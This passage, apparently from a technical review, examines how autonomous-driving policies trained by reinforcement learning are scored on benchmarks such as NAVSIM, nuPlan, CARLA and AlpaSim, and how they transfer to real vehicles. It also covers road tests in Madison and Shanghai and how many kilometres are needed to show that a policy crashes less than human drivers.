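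The table applies the formula to the average components of the human drivers and of DriveZero-Scale, the version of Xiaomi's camera policy that trained on extra simulated scenes.

| | Human drivers | Points | DriveZero-Scale | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (weight 5/12) | 87.5 | 36.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 |
| Time to collision (5/12) | 100 | 41.7 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| Comfort (2/12) | 99.9 | 16.7 | 99.9 | 16.7 |
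| Weighted average | | 94.8 | | 95.7 |
| No at-fault collision | 100 | × 1 | 99.2 | × 0.992 |
| Stayed on the road | 100 | × 1 | 99.4 | × 0.994 |
| Result by hand | | 94.8 | | 94.4 |
| Published score | | 94.8 | | 95.3 |

The policy scores below the human drivers when its score is calculated by hand from the averaged components. The published score is higher because the benchmark scores each scene before averaging, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged components for this reason. A scene with a crash scores 0 regardless of its other components, and it has probably failed on time to collision too. The hand calculation penalizes both failures. If every scene with a crash or a road departure had also scored 0 for time to collision and progress, the true average would be about 95.5, so the published 95.3 is plausible.

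### What "better than the human driver" means

The humans' perfect safety scores are partly due to how the scenes were chosen. To remove labelling errors and guarantee that each scene had a solution, NAVSIM's developers discarded every scene in which the human path scored below 80. A path that crashes into a road user or leaves the road scores 0, one that hits a stationary object scores at most 50, and one that fails on time to collision scores at most 58. The test therefore contains no scene in which the human failed on any of these, so a planner can at best match the human drivers on safety.

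The policy can score higher than human drivers on progress, which NAVSIM measures against the path that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed finds when it has the true positions of everyone on the road. A person who hesitates while a pedestrian decides whether to cross makes less progress than that path allows.

DriveZero-Scale's five extra points of progress added 2.1 points to its score. Its time-to-collision failures lowered it by 1.1, and its crashes and road departures by about another 0.4. The policy scored better than the human driver because it got further in these four-second plans, by enough to outweigh being less safe. With about 12,000 test scenes, an at-fault score of 99.2 corresponds to roughly 100 scenes in which the policy caused a collision and the human did not. Some of those crashes might not have happened if the policy could have replanned after half a second. Even so, few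 passengers would accept less safety in exchange for more progress. EponaX, which scored 92.5 on this test, still needed 3 to 5 safety interventions per 100 km on real streets.

### One human drive in three kinds of traffic

nuPlan's closed-loop score has a similar form. Jaeger and colleagues give its weights as 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

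Running the recorded human path through the benchmark shows how much the traffic affects the result. Only the other vehicles change from column to column. The last column comes from *nuPlan-R*, which uses a traffic model trained on recordings.

| Score of the recorded human path | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 80.3 | – |
| Random scenes | 94.0 | 75.9 | 94.3 |
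| Hard scenes | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In replayed traffic, every car is where it was when the human chose the path. IDM cars start in the same places but then follow the centre of their lanes at speeds set by the formula. Suppose the human pulled away from a junction 10 metres behind another car, and both accelerated equally. If the IDM version of the car ahead accelerates by 1 m/s² less, the gap closes in about 4.5 seconds and the car following the recorded path hits it. A real driver would have eased off the accelerator. The 13 points lost on Val14 therefore measure how far IDM traffic departs from the recording, not how well the human drove.

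The learned traffic gives almost the same scores as replay, so its cars must have moved much as the real ones did. That makes it a fairer setting for the human path, but we can't tell from these scores whether its cars would respond as people do to a policy that drives differently from the recorded driver.

Val14 also leaves little to negotiate. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve it, since PDM-Closed scores 92 there without ever changing lanes. On their own set of 1,000 difficult scenes, the same planner scored 24 among IDM cars. Their formula is stricter, because a drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal:

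score = (no at-fault collision) · (stayed on the road) · (reached goal) · (0.5·alignment + 0.3·centring + 0.2·comfort)

Testing with only one kind of traffic would also have hidden how much more often that study's self-play policy crashed among unfamiliar drivers.

### Long routes in CARLA

In CARLA, each infraction multiplies the driving score by a factor below 1, so longer routes give lower scores. If the factor is 0.7 and the car commits one infraction per kilometre, it scores 70 on a 1-kilometre route and 17 on a 5-kilometre route, though it drives equally well on both. Scores from different sets of routes are therefore hard to compare.

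Newer tests use shorter routes and more of them. Bench2Drive, which runs on CARLA, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of situation, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). It also reports a success rate, which counts only drives that reach the destination in time without breaking a traffic rule (*DriveDPO*, 2025). Both measures depend on how the benchmark defines an infraction, and the Tartu policies lost many points because their training used a different definition of running a red light.

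CARLA's results also vary from one run to the next, whereas NAVSIM gives a fixed planner the same score every time.

### Realistic images in closed loop

In AlpaSim, a drive scores 0 if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road, or strays more than 4 metres to either side of the recorded path. The 4-metre limit is there because the images deteriorate further out. Otherwise, a drive that covers a share p of its route scores min(p/0.8, 1), so covering 80% of the route earns full marks.

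A drive counts as a failure if the car leaves the corridor, even if the driving was harmless. Of the 65 drives that Argus failed on AlpaSim's PAI scenes, 19 ended with the car leaving the corridor. Yin and colleagues show one of these in which the car hit nothing and stayed on the road.

HUGSIM's scores depend heavily on the settings. The official score is based on the path the planner proposes at each step, and an alternative score is based on the path the car drove. Developers can also set the planner to decide either four or ten times a second. Yin and colleagues ran the same planners on the same 436 scenes in all four combinations. UniAD is an older camera planner that imitates human driving.

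| Setting | Argus | UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 decisions a second, proposed path | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| 4 decisions a second, driven path | 57.4 | 39.4 |
| 10 decisions a second, proposed path | 67.0 | 37.0 |
| 10 decisions a second, driven path | 69.6 | 46.0 |

The choice of settings adds 16 points to each planner, more than separates many rivals in published tables.

### Cars that do not brake

Replayed traffic penalises slow driving in a way that real traffic mostly would not, because the replayed cars do not react to the policy. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 12 m/s with another car following 20 metres behind. If the policy travels at 8 m/s, the replayed car hits it from behind after five seconds. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, attributed most interventions in non-reactive simulation to this kind of naive collision.

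Yin and colleagues measured the effect while examining why extra training had raised their policy's score on the PAI scenes by 28 points. After self-play alone, other cars rear-ended the policy's car in 147 of the 441 scenes. After the extra training, mostly among replayed cars, that happened in 13. AlpaSim does not count such a collision as a failure, but the collision cuts the drive's progress short.

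Almost all of the 28-point gain came from progress. The drop in failed drives from 54 to 40 accounts for about 3 points. Yin and colleagues trace about two thirds of the gain to the 147 scenes, and they call the collisions in those scenes an artefact of replay.

Some of the improvement is probably real. The policy had practised in towns and cities, while some of the test scenes are on motorways, where a slow car is a hazard even among human drivers. The policy's average speed rose by more than a third, and it failed less often. But human drivers usually brake for a slower car, so most of the 134 collisions that disappeared would probably not have happened on a real road. The policy's HUGSIM score fell after this training, which also suggests that it mostly learned to keep pace with cars that cannot slow down. Running both versions in the same 441 scenes, with following cars that can brake,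 would show how much of the gain remains.

The type of simulated traffic can also change which policy looks better. Odyssey, a benchmark of 100 scenes, tests policies in both replayed and reactive traffic. Argus and its larger version, Argus+, scored nearly the same in replayed traffic, at 48.8 and 49.0, but in reactive traffic Argus scored 47.2 and Argus+ scored 53.4.

### Who is at fault

Since replayed cars drive into the tested car, benchmarks have to excuse some collisions. NAVSIM ignores collisions that happen while the tested car is stationary, as well as some hits from behind. This rule also excuses some bad driving, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction for no reason is not considered at fault when another car hits it. NAVSIM's developers suspect that the rule also explains why planners with cameras all round did no better than one that used only front-facing cameras,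 since what happens behind the car hardly affects the score.

At-fault collision rates can also make overly cautious policies look better than they are. On the PAI scenes, a version of the camera planner DrivoR caused collisions in 3.4% of drives and Argus in 5.2%, but DrivoR covered only 42% of its route, while Argus covered 91%. DrivoR drove 0.9 km per at-fault collision or road departure, and Argus drove 1.9 km.

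### Training on the test's own score

Many developers now use a benchmark's scoring formula as the training reward and then report the score from the same formula as their result. *FlowR2A* (2026) does this with NAVSIM, and DriveZero also trained on NAVSIM's components. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after such optimisation. Direction is the benchmark's own measure of whether the car drives the right way along its lane. Jitter adds up the changes in how sharply the planned path bends.

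| Planner | NAVSIM score | Direction | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small version | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All four scores rose, but the first two planners drove the wrong way more often and planned much more jagged paths. NAVSIM v1 checks driving direction but gives it a weight of zero in the score. When Zhu and colleagues shifted 42 planned paths sideways, so that the car travelled almost nine metres against the traffic direction on average, the scores hardly changed. The comfort check also does little to penalise jagged paths, because planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases and the simulated controller smooths a jagged plan before the benchmark grades it.

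NoRD improved on nearly everything. It chooses from a fixed set of paths recorded from human driving, which may have kept it from exploiting the gaps, and it also had the most room to improve. So optimising for the score doesn't always make the driving worse, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it did. Zhu and colleagues also found that some closed-loop gains turned into losses when they changed how the simulator carried out the plans.

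NAVSIM v2 closes some of these gaps. Driving the wrong way or running a red light now multiplies the score by a penalty, as a collision does, and the average now includes lane keeping and a second comfort term. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes two further changes. The benchmark does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. It also tests the planner a second time, from artificial camera views near where its first plan ends, and multiplies the two scores. On v2's hard scenes, DriveZero-Scale scored 82.3 in the first stage and 69.1 in the second, for a total of 57.1.

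### How much a score varies by chance

Training the same network again with different random numbers gives a different policy. NAVSIM's developers trained one planner, TransFuser, three times and got scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. DriveZero-Scale beat the human drivers by half a point, but *DriveZero* gives only one score for that policy, so another training run might not have beaten them.

Closed-loop scores vary more. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their self-play policy three times. In cautious traffic, it averaged 40.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6, while their hybrid planner averaged 39.1 with a standard deviation of 4.7. These scores are too close to rank the two.

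Picking the best of many saved versions of a policy, or checkpoints, can also raise its score by chance. Xiaomi's comparison of self-play variants reports the best checkpoint of each run. NAVSIM v1 has no standard validation set, so developers have to set aside some of the training data to choose a checkpoint. Yin and colleagues held out 300 training scenes to choose checkpoints and settings for Argus.

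### Reading a reported score

- Check whether the other cars replayed a recording, followed IDM or used a learned model.
- Find out whether the policy trained in the same traffic or on the benchmark's own formula. If it did, give more weight to a test that played no part in training.
- Look at the components. A higher total may hide a trade of safety for progress.
- Ask for all collisions as well as at-fault ones, and divide them by the distance driven.
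- Before accepting a comparison with human drivers, find out which scenes the developers removed and whether the recorded path could react.
- Make sure that both planners used the same version of the benchmark, the same scenes and the same number of decisions a second.
- Count the training runs, and distrust any lead smaller than the spread between them.

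## Putting the policy on a real vehicle

In simulation, developers decide how the car responds to steering, what the policy observes and how other road users move, none of which they control on a real street. Before a policy drives a real car, they look for each difference between the simulation and the street, and either correct for it on the vehicle or build it into the training.

### Where simulation and the road differ

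Differences in the vehicle are the easiest to measure. In the kinematic bicycle model, a car turns on a circle of radius L / tan δ, where L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the steering angle. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) moved a policy from a CARLA car with a 2.875-metre wheelbase to a van with a 3.67-metre one. To turn on a 10-metre radius, the car needs 16 degrees of steering and the van 20. With the car's 16 degrees, the van would turn on a 12.8-metre radius and finish a right-angle turn 2.8 metres too far out, which is most of a lane.

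A real car also responds late, because the camera, computer, motor and brakes all take time to work. In the van, processing took 27 of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision, not counting the camera and the link to the controls. In Xiaomi's simulator, which *DriveZero* describes, acceleration has a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so the car makes about 63% of a requested change in that time, during which it travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. A policy trained only with instant responses may repeat a command that has not yet taken effect, and then overshoot.

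Perception errors can be larger still. A real car's software misses some road users, misjudges the positions of others and gets no information about anyone hidden behind a parked van. Huang and colleagues turned the image from one front camera into an overhead map and compared it with the true map in 200 CARLA scenes. They divided the overlap between the two by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.35, while lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights each scored below 0.01, partly because the software placed objects near their true positions rather than exactly on them.

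Projects also use different maps. Sisask and colleagues train their policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, so it trains at the junctions where they want it to drive. Roadworks can make such a map out of date overnight. Xiaomi's cars map the road as they drive, and the planner in *EponaX* uses standard navigation data, such as the route, upcoming turns, recommended lanes and speed limits. Huang and colleagues recorded their route by driving it once by hand.

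Developers cannot measure other drivers' behaviour in advance in the same way, because people's responses depend partly on how the policy drives. Developers prepare for this mainly through their choice of simulated traffic.

Huang and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. They argue that developers can close the part due to sensing and vehicle dynamics without training on the road, but that unfamiliar roads and traffic situations require more varied training. Their policy, trained in one CARLA town, completed between 0% and 10% of routes in four others. The original version, which received a perfect map, did just as badly, so better cameras and steering would not have helped. Their division does not separately account for how people react to an automated car.

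### Varying what developers cannot measure

Some properties of a car change after anyone has measured them, as tyres wear, passengers get in and rain reduces grip. *Domain randomisation* prepares a policy for this by drawing the simulator's settings at random for each drive. Training then maximises an average over many slightly different cars:

max over π of E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one set of settings and J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return with those settings.

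Sisask and colleagues randomly draw three numbers for each simulated vehicle. One is a friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3, which limits the car's total acceleration to μ × 9.81 m/s². They added this limit because their simulated cars were taking sharp bends at impossible speeds. On a bend with a radius of 15 metres, a car now runs wide above 10.1 m/s with the lowest friction and above 13.8 m/s with the highest. The other two numbers are gains between 0.9 and 1.1, one multiplying every steering command and the other every acceleration command.

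The Tartu policy receives none of the three numbers, so it has to steer, observe the result and correct it. Gigaflow also varied how its cars responded, but it gave the network each car's settings, which the network could use to decide how hard to steer. If the Tartu policy commands a 10-degree steering angle in a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, the car turns with a radius of 15.9 metres at a gain of 1 and 17.7 metres at a gain of 0.9. Without a correction, a right-angle turn at the lower gain would end 1.8 metres too far out. A policy trained only with commands that worked exactly would have had no practice at correcting this error.

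Varying the hidden gains during training allowed the Tartu policies to drive in CARLA. Without this variation, the cars steered too much or too little to make meaningful progress, because CARLA does not take acceleration and steering angle as direct commands and its cars respond in a more complicated way than those in the training simulator. This transfer was between two simulators, and driving a real car in Tartu remains the goal.

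Randomisation prepares a policy only for conditions within the randomised range. A friction coefficient of 0.7 is typical of dry asphalt, but packed snow and ice are closer to 0.1 to 0.3, and Tartu has snowy winters. The policy's hardest braking, 4 m/s², stops a car from 50 km/h in 24 metres. With friction of 0.2, stopping takes 49 metres. Developers could widen the range to include ice, but a policy that can't tell ice from dry road would have to drive cautiously on both. Only one of the two Tartu networks could in principle judge the grip from how the car has been responding, because the other has no memory of recent steps.

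Training for robustness can also lower benchmark scores. Xiaomi trained self-play versions of DriveRL with and without three disturbances: gaps in the recorded history, random errors in the car's response, and cars ahead that brake suddenly. The version trained with the disturbances scored 0.8 points lower on average across the six nuPlan tests. The tests use clean histories and a car that responds predictably, so choosing by score would favor the version less prepared for the road.

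### Practising with flawed perception

Xiaomi trained the policy that drives its real cars on reconstructed scenes that software had labeled after each recorded drive. It also mixed in the detections that the car's own perception software made during the drive, to serve as degraded input.

Recorded perception errors are probably better for training than invented ones. Random noise would shift each position independently, while real software may miss the same cyclist, half-hidden behind a van, for a second or more, which matters much more to a car about to turn. But the recorded errors depend on the path the recording car took. If the simulated car moves two metres further forward, a real camera might see the cyclist past the van, while the recorded detections would still omit the cyclist.

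Huang and colleagues instead ran the perception software inside the simulator. Their policy first learned new controls over about a million training steps with CARLA's true overhead map. It then trained for another 500,000 steps on maps that the van's own software made from CARLA's camera images. Changing the controls and the maps together had made training unstable.

Each change made so that the policy could run on the van lowered its success rate in the town where it had trained. The rate fell from 57% with the true map and CARLA's controls to 37% with the new controls, and to 27% when the camera-based map also replaced the true one. The original policy, given the camera-based map with no further training, succeeded in 20% of drives. The difference between 27% and 20% is about two drives in 30, so how much the extra training helped is uncertain.

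The researchers also prove a lower limit on how well the policy will do on the real vehicle. One term subtracts 2Rd / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step and d, between 0 and 1, measures how much real observations differ from those in training. With their γ of 0.98, this term is 5,000Rd. The return can't exceed 50R, so the limit guarantees nothing unless d is below about 0.01 or 0.02. Simulator and street images are unlikely to produce maps that similar.

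### Choosing which version to install

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and their rewards keep fluctuating after learning has levelled off. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, show this for a humanoid robot learning to walk. Its reward peaked around the 3,000th round of training, dipped, and then fluctuated within a band until the 20,000th. They write that engineers usually try several high-scoring versions on the real machine and keep the best. With a car, each trial requires a safety driver, a route and hours of driving.

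Khor and Weng rank the versions by how badly they might do if the real world differed somewhat from the simulator. Let q(s) be how often state s occurs in simulation and ψ(s) the reward there. Their method finds the frequencies ρ(s) that give the lowest average reward while staying close to q:

minimise Σ ρ(s)ψ(s), subject to Σ [ ρ(s)²/q(s) − ρ(s) ] ≤ k

The constant k sets how much the real world may differ from the simulator. Suppose version A gets a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.95, while version B gets 0.94 everywhere. With k = 0.44, the bad states can become three times as common, which lowers A's average to 0.85 and leaves B's at 0.94. B therefore does better in the worst case, even though A has the higher average in the simulator.

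They report that this ranking worked well for walking robots in the laboratory. Their proof that it is more reliable than simulated reward is less convincing for cars, because it relies on the claim that rewards vary less in the worst case than in simulation. The opposite is true when crashes are rare. If crashes make up 1% of states in simulation and 5% in the worst case, rewards vary more in the worst case. The method is a sensible way to avoid fragile versions of the policy, but they did not test it on driving. Developers can also test each version in kinds of traffic that it did not train in, as Distelzweig and colleagues did with their self-play policy.

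### The road tests

There is little published road evidence on reinforcement learning in cities, and the tests differ in what the policy had learned by reinforcement.

| Test | Vehicle and route | Safety driver | Amount of driving | Interventions | Learned by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Small electric car, 250-metre private lane, no traffic | Yes | 11 attempts at learning | Ended the attempts | Steering and speed, on the road itself |
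| Huang and colleagues, April 2026 | Electric Ford van, two streets in Madison, Wisconsin | Yes | 60 attempts at three staged tasks | 4 in the 20 stop-sign attempts | Choice of path and speed, in CARLA |
| *DriveZero*, September 2026 | Small Xiaomi fleet, crowded urban road | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | All driving decisions, in simulation |
| *EponaX*, November 2026 | Car with six cameras, four loops in Shanghai | Yes | 236 km | 64 | Nothing reported for the road version |

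In the 2018 experiment, the reward was in effect the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. In 2019, Osiński and colleagues moved a policy from simulation to a real car. The policy received a single camera image and a copy of it in which another network had labelled each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Labelled images look more alike in simulation and reality than raw ones, and Huang and colleagues rely on the same idea. The Nashville test used far more cars than any of these experiments, but its policy only set their speed on a motorway.

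### A policy from CARLA in a Ford van

Huang and colleagues trained their policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Part of the reward came from models that compare the scene with descriptions of situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. These models are used only during training, so the van runs a small network. The policy chooses a speed and a curvature κ, the inverse of the turn's radius. The formula δ = arctan(Lκ), where L is the van's wheelbase, converts the curvature into a steering angle, and a conventional controller holds the speed. Preparing the van and its route took about 35 minutes, and the policy did no training on the road.

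The test took place on 23 December 2025, with a speed limit of 15 km/h. The van followed a car, passed an obstacle in its lane, and stopped at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crosswalk. The researchers also tested a second policy on the van, with a simpler reward based on comparing images with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision.

| Task | Successes in 20 attempts, richer reward | Successes in 20 attempts, simpler reward |
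|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Passing an obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at the sign | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 attempts with the richer reward and in 16 with the simpler one. That gap is too large to be chance in the road trials, but luck in training could explain part of it, because each policy on the van came from a single training run. The success rates are also imprecise. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%.

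The van succeeded more often on the road than in simulation because the road tasks were easier. The simulated drives ran through dense traffic and signalled junctions, where 9 of 30 ended in a collision and 13 in a red-light violation. The researchers say the road results are not evidence that the policy can handle more complex places.

The speed limit may also have helped. When the researchers played recorded images from the van through the policy, its target speed in the stop-sign recordings was 32.4 km/h on clear frames and 30.0 km/h on frames with a pedestrian or other hazard. Both are about twice the limit, which would have held the van to 15 km/h either way. But the van usually did stop in the live trials, and replayed images are a poor guide to what a policy does once its own braking changes the view. The trials don't show whether the van would stop in time at 30 km/h.

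### DriveRL in dense traffic

Xiaomi's road test is closer to ordinary city driving. The company trained this version of DriveRL on its own recordings instead of nuPlan's, with self-play and extensive domain randomisation. On the real cars, separate programs detect road users, map the road and supply the goal points, while DriveRL controls the car.

The published evidence is a video of one drive on a crowded urban road, which shows that the policy can drive in dense traffic. *DriveZero* does not report the distance driven, the number of interventions or a failure rate. The nuPlan scores cannot substitute for these figures, because they come from a version trained on different data and without self-play. Xiaomi has not published a road comparison with a version trained without self-play.

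### Four loops in Shanghai

*EponaX* gives the most detailed road figures. Horizon Robotics' planner runs on two graphics cards in the car and makes a new plan ten times a second. The team drove each of four loops three times, by day and night, in rain and on some stretches of highway.

| Loop | Distance | All interventions | Safety-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiang Innovation Park | 58.4 km | 18 | 6 |
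| Zhangjiang East and Sunqiao | 58.1 km | 16 | 2 |
| Chuansha | 58.9 km | 18 | 2 |
| Caotanghe | 61.0 km | 12 | 2 |

The driver intervened about once every 3.7 km. The abstract reports 3 to 5 safety-related interventions per 100 km, but the rate was 5.1 over the whole test and 10.3 on the Zhangjiang Innovation Park loop. Only 12 interventions were safety-related, so the true average could be between about 2.6 and 8.9 per 100 km.

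The safety-related count covers wide turns and similar failures but leaves out 24 interventions at traffic lights, which the researchers class with rule-following problems. Running a red light is at least as dangerous as turning wide, though in some of these cases the car may have been slow to move on green. Adding all 24 would raise the rate to about 15 interventions per 100 km. The car passed 570 lights, so the driver intervened at about one light in 24.

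The team also drove one lap of the Zhangjiang Innovation Park loop with each of several planner variants and compared the results with the variants' NAVSIM scores.

| Variant | NAVSIM v1 score | Interventions on one lap |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the car's current action | 90.7 | 63 |
| Does not receive it | 90.2 | 8 |
| Planner uses only the last layer of the network | 90.2 | 76 |
| Planner uses all 28 layers | 90.3 | 9 |
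| Trained to predict only future scenes | 91.0 | 13 |
| Trained to predict the current scene as well | 91.3 | 8 |

The scores differ by little more than a point, while the interventions range from 8 to 76. In the first pair, the variant with the higher score drove far worse. With one lap each, the difference between 13 and 8 interventions could easily be chance, but the differences between 63 and 8 and between 76 and 9 could not.

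The first pair suggests why the benchmark missed the problem. The variant that received its current action as an input tended to continue that action even when the traffic changed. In NAVSIM, the plan starts from the human driver's motion, so continuing that motion is often a good plan. On the road, the planner's last action becomes its next input, so a car waiting at a red light may keep waiting when the light turns green. The variant with this input moved off properly at 13% of opportunities, compared with 92% for the variant without it.

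These figures do not show how reinforcement learning performs on the road. *EponaX* describes reward fine-tuning only for the models adapted to NAVSIM, using NAVSIM's training scenes. It reports no such step for the road version, which plans six seconds ahead instead of four and learned from recorded driving. The results still matter for reinforcement learning because many developers use benchmark scores as rewards. A reward equal to the NAVSIM score would hardly have distinguished the variant that needed 9 interventions from the one that needed 76.

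### Learning from interventions

Interventions, also called disengagements, worked as a training signal in 2018 because the car failed every few metres. A policy that drives reasonably well produces far too few of them to learn from. The Shanghai car had one safety-related intervention every 20 km, while DriveRL trained for up to 52 billion steps in simulation. Developers therefore get more from interventions by investigating their causes than by training on them.

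In Shanghai, about four in five interventions involved rules or navigation, mostly responses to traffic lights and lanes that did not match the route. This suggests that the car had more trouble understanding signals and directions than handling other drivers. The Horizon team compared three versions of the planner, trained to predict the scene up to 1, 10 or 20 seconds ahead. With longer prediction, compliance with traffic lights rose from 76% to 86% to 95%, and interventions on one lap fell from 23 to 9 to 5.

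The cause of an intervention determines which part of the policy's training to change. If the car turns wide, developers can check the steering calibration or widen the range of the random gains. If it misses a light, the cause may be perception, or a reward whose rule differs from the law, as in Tartu. If it can't find a gap in traffic, the simulated drivers may have yielded more readily than real ones do.

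Developers can then rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the policy practise it. After the takeover, however, the recording shows how the safety driver braked and how other people reacted, so replaying it cannot show whether the policy would have crashed. A traffic model that reacts to the policy can give an answer, but the answer's accuracy depends on the model's.

Takeover counts also depend on the safety driver, since a cautious one takes over sooner. In Shanghai, the driver also judged whether the car moved off and braked promptly enough. The team used the same car, route and procedure for every variant, so comparing the variants is fairer than comparing them with another company's figures. Repeatedly fixing a policy on the same loops can overfit it to them, so a final test needs unfamiliar streets.

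### How many kilometres would be enough

Interventions are common enough to count over a few hundred kilometres, but crashes are not. Suppose crashes happen at random at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−λn). American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less often, a test must be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a crash:

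e^(−n/829,000) = 0.05, so n = 829,000 × ln 20 ≈ 2.5 million km

A test car that averages 30 km/h for ten hours a day covers about 110,000 km a year, so 23 cars would need a year to finish the test. One crash would raise the required distance to 3.9 million km, and two crashes would raise it to 5.2 million.

A car has to crash much less often than American drivers to have a good chance of covering 2.5 million km without a crash. One that crashes half as often has a 22% chance, and one that crashes a tenth as often has a 74% chance. After any substantial change to the policy, the earlier kilometres may no longer count.

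The Shanghai test covered 236 km, about 10,000 times too few. Even without a crash, it could show only that the crash rate was below about one per 79 km. A city comparison needs less driving. The ride-hailing study in San Francisco found up to one crash per 24,800 km, and showing a lower rate would take 74,000 km without a crash. Both crash counts would also have to cover the same kinds of contact on similar streets.

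Intervention counts are a poor substitute for crash counts because nobody knows how many interventions prevented a crash. Without anyone to intervene, the Shanghai car could have matched the American rate only if fewer than one in 42,000 of its safety-related interventions had prevented a crash.

### What a fleet's record can show

Large commercial fleets do cover these distances. Waymo's had driven more than 200 million miles (320 million km) without a human driver by August 2026. That is enough to measure the safety of the service, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed to it. The cars' safety also depends on training from human driving, several kinds of sensors, the validation layer that can reject a plan, and the company's decisions about where and when they operate. A stricter validation layer could make up for a weaker planner, for example, and leave the safety record the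 same. Waymo has also changed many of these factors over those miles.

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a company could randomly assign two versions of the planner to identical cars on the same streets, with only one version trained on rewards. Suppose one version has a crash every 829,000 km and the other has 20% fewer crashes per kilometre. Each version would have to drive about 290 million km to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The combined distance is nearly twice what Waymo had driven by August 2026. Counting hard braking or interventions instead would require far less driving, but someone would first have to show that a planner with fewer of them also has fewer crashes.
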